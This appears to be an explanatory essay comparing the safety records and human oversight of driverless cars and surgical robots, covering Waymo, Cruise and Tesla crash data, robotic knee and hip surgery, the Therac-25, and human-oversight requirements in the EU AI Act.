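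The injury result is closer to Waymo's own. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans* that the IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo claims 82% over a much longer distance. The two analyses used different methods, but both relied on crash reports that Waymo had filed. Austin was the exception in the IIHS data. Waymo opened to the public there only in March 2025, after the study period, so it had driven few miles in the city. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 21 million miles there.

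IIHS president David Harkey said the cars were safer "on a limited scale", according to Carrier Management (2026). CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS also concluded that the federal reporting system could not track a large expansion.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids relying on mileage by comparing the mix of crash types among all companies' driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If a company exaggerated its mileage, its crash rate would look too low, but the proportions of its crash types would not change. The results fit Kusano and colleagues' finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most. They can't confirm the 82% figure, because the mix of crashes doesn't show whether driverless cars crash less overall.

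### Cruise: the same step with a worse result

Waymo's success does not mean that any company could have removed its drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two companies that ran driverless cars in San Francisco. It found that Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, counting minor ones, while Cruise had 58.6 during its driverless pilot and 63.9 in full service. These rates come from about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but a fourfold difference is too large to be luck.

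Cruise had given a very different account of its record in April 2023, when it said that its cars had 54% fewer collisions over a million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers. A company can make its cars look safer by comparing them with a high human crash rate, which is why the IIHS result matters so much for Waymo.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over to the kerb, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor collision. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before it stopped again.

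The car caused part of the harm by moving to reach a safe stop. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have got out to look, although the driver of the Nissan fled. Remote staff could not fill that role, because the car finished the manoeuvre within seconds.

The day after the crash, Cruise staff played a video of it to regulators over an unreliable internet connection and did not mention the dragging, although many people at Cruise already knew about it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024, and later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

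In a table of crash rates, all of this would appear as one injury crash that another driver started. The case also shows that the accuracy of the federal reports depends on the companies that write them. There is no sign that Waymo has hidden a crash, but an outsider could not easily tell from the reports alone if it had.

### Tesla's taxis and supervised cars

Much less is known about Tesla's taxis. The news site Electrek counted 14 crashes in the federal reports up to the middle of January 2026, and estimated that the taxis had driven about 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. An employee who could stop the car was on board for nearly all of those miles. The rate looks similar to Waymo's early one in San Francisco, but NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts in June 2025, just before Tesla's service opened, so Tesla's count probably leaves out some bumps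 that Waymo's included. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders could not judge whether the software, the employee or another driver was at fault.

Tesla does not appear to have published a crash rate for its cars without monitors. Their total in September was a million miles. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about three injury crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would greatly change the result. Over ten million miles, the benchmark would be about 32 crashes, enough for a useful comparison. But Tesla's December figure of ten million miles may include miles with a monitor, and combining the two would hide the effect of removing the monitor.

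Tesla also says that drivers who use its supervised driving system go several times as far between serious crashes as the average American. This figure measures the software and the driver together. If the driver corrects a dangerous software error, no crash occurs and the record improves. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and many use it on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than cities. Waymo's cars have to handle every street on the route by themselves.

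The federal order also requires less reporting for supervised systems. Companies need to report only the more serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag inflates or somebody goes to hospital, and they may not learn of a crash if the car can't send data. The best independent evidence on supervised systems comes from the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which studied systems from Nissan and BMW in 2024 and found little sign that they prevented crashes beyond what automatic braking already did. Those systems are simpler than Tesla's, so the result doesn't settle whether Tesla's drivers are safer, but it suggests that adding automation to a human driver is not enough by itself to improve safety.

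### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, sometimes after stopping. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars for a software fix it had already installed.

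The fix seems to have failed, at least at first. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported finishing the update on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is not public, so "most" could mean a dozen or a hundred. In one of the later incidents, in January, a Waymo passed the Austin bus on a remote assistant's wrong advice. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

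A yearly survey by state school-transport officials suggests that human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses, about 40 million times in a school year, which would be roughly once every 80,000 miles of American driving. Waymo may well do it less often per mile, but the two counts come from methods too different for a reliable comparison. Regulators still have good reason to worry, because a fault in shared software puts children at risk at every bus stop in the fleet's area until the company fixes it, whereas one careless driver endangers the children on one route.

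### Emergency vehicles and road works

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin killed three people and wounded fifteen, by the FBI's count. An empty Waymo blocking Nueces Street forced an ambulance on its way there to take another route. A police officer drove the Waymo into a garage. Over the next twenty minutes, firefighters reported as many as five more Waymos in the way, according to Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*. There is no public evidence that the detour caused a death, but crash statistics would not have included one.

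Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that in July 2026 NHTSA told driverless-car companies it had found a pattern of their vehicles interfering with emergency services. It wanted changes by the end of that month, according to KFYI's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). California's more specific rules, which took effect on 1 July, require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and move their cars out of an area within two minutes of an order to leave. Dispatchers had waited far longer than that for Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.

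Problems at emergency scenes have continued. On 20 November a Waymo in Phoenix moved forward into a crash scene that police were taping off. A local station's video appeared to show the car driving through the tape. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, Waymo says the tape had come loose and fallen in front of the car, which crept forward and then stopped when an officer signalled. Both sides agree that the officer had to call Waymo's support staff before the car left.

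Road works have been the most persistent problem. Waymo recalled its fleet in June after its cars had missed ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove into one in May with him and his fiancée inside, told CBS News that the car sped up as it passed the signs and that police chased it. The two incidents that led to California's freeway ban in November happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. In one, Highway Patrol officers had to use their own vehicles to keep a Waymo from passing them while they cleared debris from Interstate 280, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

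Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the other incident, on US 101, and that its cars hit nothing. California's regulator nevertheless called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Both can be right, since a car that drives among road workers at speed may pass them safely many times before it kills one. Waymo's published comparison can't resolve the disagreement, because its benchmarks are for surface streets and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyse.

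### Did the cars need a driver?

Waymo's driverless cars appear to be considerably safer than the average human driver on the city streets where Waymo chooses to operate, with remote help available. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but none of the objections comes close to eliminating it for injury crashes. This is good evidence that a car doesn't always need a person in the driver's seat to be safe. It doesn't show that Waymo's earlier safety drivers were unnecessary, because the software improved over millions of miles while they watched it.

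Cruise removed its drivers in the same city and at about the same time as Waymo, but its cars crashed four times as often. Cruise also had far more remote assistants per car than Waymo has now, so more remote help did not make up for weaker software. Safety seems to have depended on how good the software was when the drivers were removed. Cruise's managers, who decided when to remove the drivers, had a strong incentive to be optimistic about the software.

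### Surgery has no comparable record

Nobody could make such a comparison for surgery, because no robot operates on patients' soft tissue without a surgeon. Even the robots that mill bone or remove prostate tissue work while a surgeon watches, so their complication rates measure the robot and the surgeon together, just as a supervised car's crash rate measures the car and the driver together.

The reporting on surgical robots is weaker too. The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries but not the number of operations each robot performs, so researchers have to get that from the manufacturers. Joint replacement registries are more useful. Australia's covers nearly every hip and knee replacement in the country and records whether the surgeon used a robot, so researchers can compare how often patients need a second operation. But it doesn't show how often surgeons stopped or corrected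 the robot, which hospitals could start recording with the robots they already have.

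## When a person can step in: driving and surgery compared

Counting how often surgeons stop their robots would show that people step in, but not whether they do it soon enough to protect anyone. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer must be able to change what the system does, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Being in control includes staying attentive. They give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, which could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

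These requirements describe the person, but successful intervention also depends on how fast things get worse and whether the machine can pause. For cars and surgical robots, five conditions are more useful to consider: enough time, enough information, the skill to act, the authority to act, and a safe stop while the person decides. The table leaves out the wish to reduce the risk because drivers and surgeons nearly always have it. The last column describes TSolution One, the bone-milling robot.

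| Condition | Supervised car | Driverless car with remote help | Robot under a surgeon's hands | Robot that cuts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Often a few seconds or less | Minutes if the car has stopped, none if a crash is close | The surgeon is already acting | Very little if the cutter nears the wrong tissue |
| Information | A full view of the road, but often no warning | Camera images and the car's question | A magnified view, usually without touch | A monitor and a view of the tool, but no warning about soft tissue |
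| Skill | Any licensed driver, who gets less practice as the software improves | Trained staff | Practice in every operation | A surgeon who must also keep up the manual operation |
| Authority | Complete | Advice that the software can reject | Complete | Can stop the robot but not change its plan partway |
| Safe stop | Unreliable without the driver | Usually possible, though the car may block the road | The instruments can pause, but the patient can't wait long | The robot can stop, but the patient can't wait long |

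A driver using a supervised system has the skill and authority to take over, but often lacks the time. In experiments, drivers take an average of 2.7 seconds to regain control, and they may never learn that they have to, because the software cannot alert them to a hazard it has not detected. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and its driver died. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that a system will hand over control whenever it encounters something unusual.

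Skilled people can also fail for lack of information. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after an automatic system kept pushing the nose down. The pilots were trained and had their hands on the controls, but Boeing had explained the system so poorly that they struggled to override it.

Waymo's remote assistants have much less authority than the driver of a supervised car, which is probably an advantage. The assistant sees the street through cameras, after a short delay, and may miss a cyclist whom the car has detected, so giving the assistant more control could make the system less safe. An assistant's wrong answer has led a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus.

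The surgeon has less control with TSolution One than with a da Vinci robot. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how surgeons in Singapore used it to replace knees. The robot makes its planned cuts and can't distinguish one kind of tissue from another, so the surgeon has to keep soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the machine with an override button.

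### Stopping a car and stopping an operation

A parked car no longer has the energy that made it dangerous, and its passengers can usually wait. Most of the disruption falls on other road users, as when waiting Waymos blocked junctions during the San Francisco blackout. A safe stop also makes up for weaknesses in the other conditions, because an assistant who needs thirty seconds to understand a scene is too slow to prevent a crash but fast enough to help a car waiting at the kerb.

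A surgical robot can also stop, but someone still has to finish the operation. In the Singapore knee replacements, a tourniquet cut off blood to the leg for 91 minutes on average once the surgeons were used to the robot. Surgeons generally try not to leave a tourniquet on for more than about two hours, so a typical operation had roughly half an hour to spare. If an artery is cut, the surgeon may have only minutes to stop the bleeding.

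The fallback therefore has to be a surgeon in the room who can take over at once and finish by hand. Surgeons have often needed this fallback. Liow and colleagues abandoned the robot in 10% of their patients and cite a report of 22% elsewhere. A common cause was that the robot's software placed the knee outside the cutter's working range. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes a lower rate in an earlier German series, in which surgeons in Frankfurt switched to the manual method in five of their first 100 robotic knee replacements, all successfully.

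Taking over from the robot can also go wrong. In Singapore, 3.2% of patients needed an early second operation because of technical errors after the team had abandoned the robot. In one patient, the shin-bone part of the new joint sat too far to the outside, and surgeons had to replace it 20 months later. The paper's percentages fit a group of 31 patients, so 3.2% is probably that one person. One case is far too few to give a reliable rate, but it is a reminder that a surgeon who takes over has to continue from wherever the robot stopped.

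More reliable robots would give surgeons less practice at finishing operations by hand. A surgeon who does 200 robotic knee replacements a year and abandons the robot in 10% of them finishes 20 by hand. If the rate falls to 1%, the surgeon finishes two by hand. Khanna and colleagues want surgeons to train in takeovers and hospitals to have procedures for converting to open or manual surgery. Some of that practice would probably have to come from simulators or from deliberately doing some operations by hand.

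A few surgical tasks have a safe stopping point. ARTAS, the hair-transplant robot, harvests one follicle at a time and could stop after any of them without endangering the patient. Trauma surgeons sometimes interrupt a major operation deliberately. They control the bleeding, cover the wound and return a day or two later when the patient is stronger. But making the patient stable enough to pause takes a surgeon's hands and judgement. A robot that could do this by itself could stop safely mid-operation, much as a driverless car can park at the kerb. However, it would need many of the soft-tissue skills that robots still lack.

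### Machines that already act on the body

Doctors already let some machines act on patients without guiding each movement. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call autonomous devices "a reality we have already accepted". The table lists their main examples.

| Machine | What a clinician decides beforehand | How the machine stays on target | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
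| Eye laser | The correction and the cut | The surgeon docks the eye to the laser | Cuts a flap in the cornea and reshapes the tissue beneath |
| Radiosurgery machine | The target in the brain and the dose | Usually a frame or mask that holds the head still | Delivers radiation that destroys the target |
| Bone-milling robot | The size and position of the implant | Pins and a frame that lock the leg to the robot | Mills the bone to fit the implant |
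| Pacemaker or implanted defibrillator | The heart rates at which it should act | Wires that sense the heart's electrical signal | Paces or shocks the heart, for years |

All of these machines have a narrow task and a target that either holds still or gives a simple signal. In its simplest mode, a pacemaker set to 60 beats a minute sends a pulse if it senses no heartbeat within one second of the last one. A clinician can understand that rule completely before turning the device on, but could not describe in advance everything a driverless car might do on a trip across town.

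Approving a plan before surgery gives the surgeon time to review it. Planning a TSolution One knee replacement on the computer takes 15 to 20 minutes, and the surgeon can change the size or angle of the implant without any risk to the patient. Once an eye laser starts, it may fire hundreds of pulses a second. The surgeon can stop the sequence but can't check each pulse, so the most important checks are on the settings and on how the eye is docked.

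With implanted defibrillators, clinicians do much of the correcting afterwards. A dangerous heart rhythm can make a person unconscious within seconds, so the device has to act without waiting for a doctor's approval. James Daubert and colleagues (2008) found that about one in nine patients in a large trial received at least one shock they did not need. The device records the heart's signal around each shock, so clinicians can identify the error later and change the settings.

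The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine controlled by software, shows what can happen when a machine's internal safeguards are weak. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people, several of whom died. Its maker had removed the hardware locks that protected patients in an earlier model. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993) describe a case in Texas in which the operator saw only the message "Malfunction 54". She was used to the machine's frequent harmless faults, so she told it to proceed, and it gave the patient a second overdose. The machine had already paused and she had the authority to stop the treatment, but she had no information indicating that she should.

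Reviewers disagree about how autonomous these devices are. Gumbs and colleagues rate eye lasers and bone milling at Level 4, and pacemakers at Level 5 "in all but name". Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3 and found no surgical robot above that. Their ratings seem closer to the scale's original definitions, which reserve Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions. The paper by Gumbs and colleagues is also an opinion piece supporting a French programme to bring more AI into operating rooms. But they are right that nobody supervises a pacemaker from one beat to the next, which makes it similar to a Level 4 car with a tiny operating domain. Lee and colleagues warn that the level alone doesn't determine the risk, which depends on the procedure.

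### Robodoc and the surgeon's hand

Bone milling fits this pattern less well because, although the bone holds still, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels around it need protecting. Robodoc, TSolution One's predecessor, began in 1986 as an idea that *Evidence for robots* credits to Howard Paul, a Californian vet, and William Bargar, an orthopaedic surgeon. *Robotics in Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Bullock, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes later tests that began with dogs and led in 1993 to a trial in 300 people needing a new hip. Surgeons used the robot on half of them. It positioned the implant in the thigh bone more accurately, but those patients' hips worked no better and they went home no sooner.

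The robot carried out the plan well, but the plan covered only bone. The complaints in Germany were about muscle damage, which a surgeon watching the operation was supposed to prevent. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* describes the surgeon's role when something unexpected happens as pressing the emergency stop. This prevents damage only if the surgeon notices the danger in time, which is difficult when the cutter is deep in the hip.

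Sources disagree about how completely surgeons abandoned these robots. *Expanding Robotic Arm-Assisted Knee Surgery* describes a gradual withdrawal of autonomous systems in the late 1990s, after great disappointment with Robodoc. Bullock and colleagues count more than 17,000 Robodoc patients by 2017. Both accounts may be partly right, since CASPAR, a similar German robot, disappeared after early studies found too many complications.

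Newer surgical robots divide the work differently. With Mako, now the most widely used robot for joint replacement, the surgeon moves the cutting arm and watches the tissue, while the robot resists if the tool reaches the edge of the planned zone. The robot can monitor that fixed boundary continuously. In a supervised car, the software drives and the person has to stay attentive to monitor it.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

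The European Union legally requires human oversight for many other kinds of AI. The AI Act calls certain systems "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants or AI that acts as a safety component in a medical device. Under Article 14 (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

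Article 14 therefore covers information, authority and a safe stop. A separate article covers skill, requiring organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. Neither article explicitly gives overseers a right to enough time. A company could argue that it complies because its staff understand the system and have a working stop button, even if errors take effect before anyone could press it. A court might decide that oversight without enough time is not effective, but no court will have to decide this for years.

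The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Cars come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 14 won't govern them directly. Article 14 may not cover a robot that only carries out a fixed plan either, because such software may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

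The Act also requires makers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on makers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the conditions of its use cause the bias. The EDPS guide describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, regardless of experience.

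### Software that acts faster than a person can read

Some software acts much faster than anyone can check. In a hypothetical case, an AI system changes settings on a company's computers 20 times a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each change. One reviewer can check two changes a minute, so the company would need ten reviewers for each system. With only one, the company would have to slow the system by 90% or have the reviewer approve a change every three seconds. Better training and more authority for the reviewer would not help much.

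In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. They expect that either the reviewer will start approving actions without really checking them, or a competitor with a less safe system will win the business. They prefer methods from safety engineering, such as limiting a system's access, making its actions reversible, and having it stop automatically when it crosses a set threshold.

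Stock exchanges introduced automatic stops of this kind after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably contributed. According to the regulators' report, prices of a key futures contract began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds, which was long enough for other traders to return. Under the new rules, a sharp move in a share's price halted trading in it for five minutes, which gave people time to work out what was happening.

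Many other programs can also stop safely if engineers design them to. Databases commonly group related changes so that either all take effect or none do, even if the system stops halfway. But nobody can recall a payment that a thief has already withdrawn, and the police can't undo an arrest that software wrongly prompted. For decisions that put people's rights at high risk, EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and "fail-safe" oversight. An action that can't be undone needs a person's review or a strict automatic limit beforehand.

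The medical devices are evidence for relying on approval beforehand only when a plan can specify what the system will do. Gumbs and colleagues concede that the autonomy in their examples is "programmed rather than learned". A plan for milling bone fixes where the robot will cut, whereas an instruction to an AI system to sort out a company's accounts leaves most of the steps open, and the manager who approved it may never see them. Approving such an instruction protects the company only if the manager also limits which accounts the system can change and how much money it can move.

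Overseers in offices may lack the authority that surgeons and drivers have. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Office staff may also not want to reduce the risk. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than biased recommendations. They tended to put their employer's interests first.

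Companies can save reviewers' time by having the system request help only when it is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe software that produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it, and otherwise a person picks from the set. In some tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all the possible answers. Waymo's remote assistance similarly relies on the car to request help. Both approaches can miss errors that the software doesn't flag as uncertain, like the truck that the Tesla missed in 2016. The chosen probability also holds only if new cases resemble those the engineers used to set it, so it is least reliable in the rare cases where a person's help would matter most.
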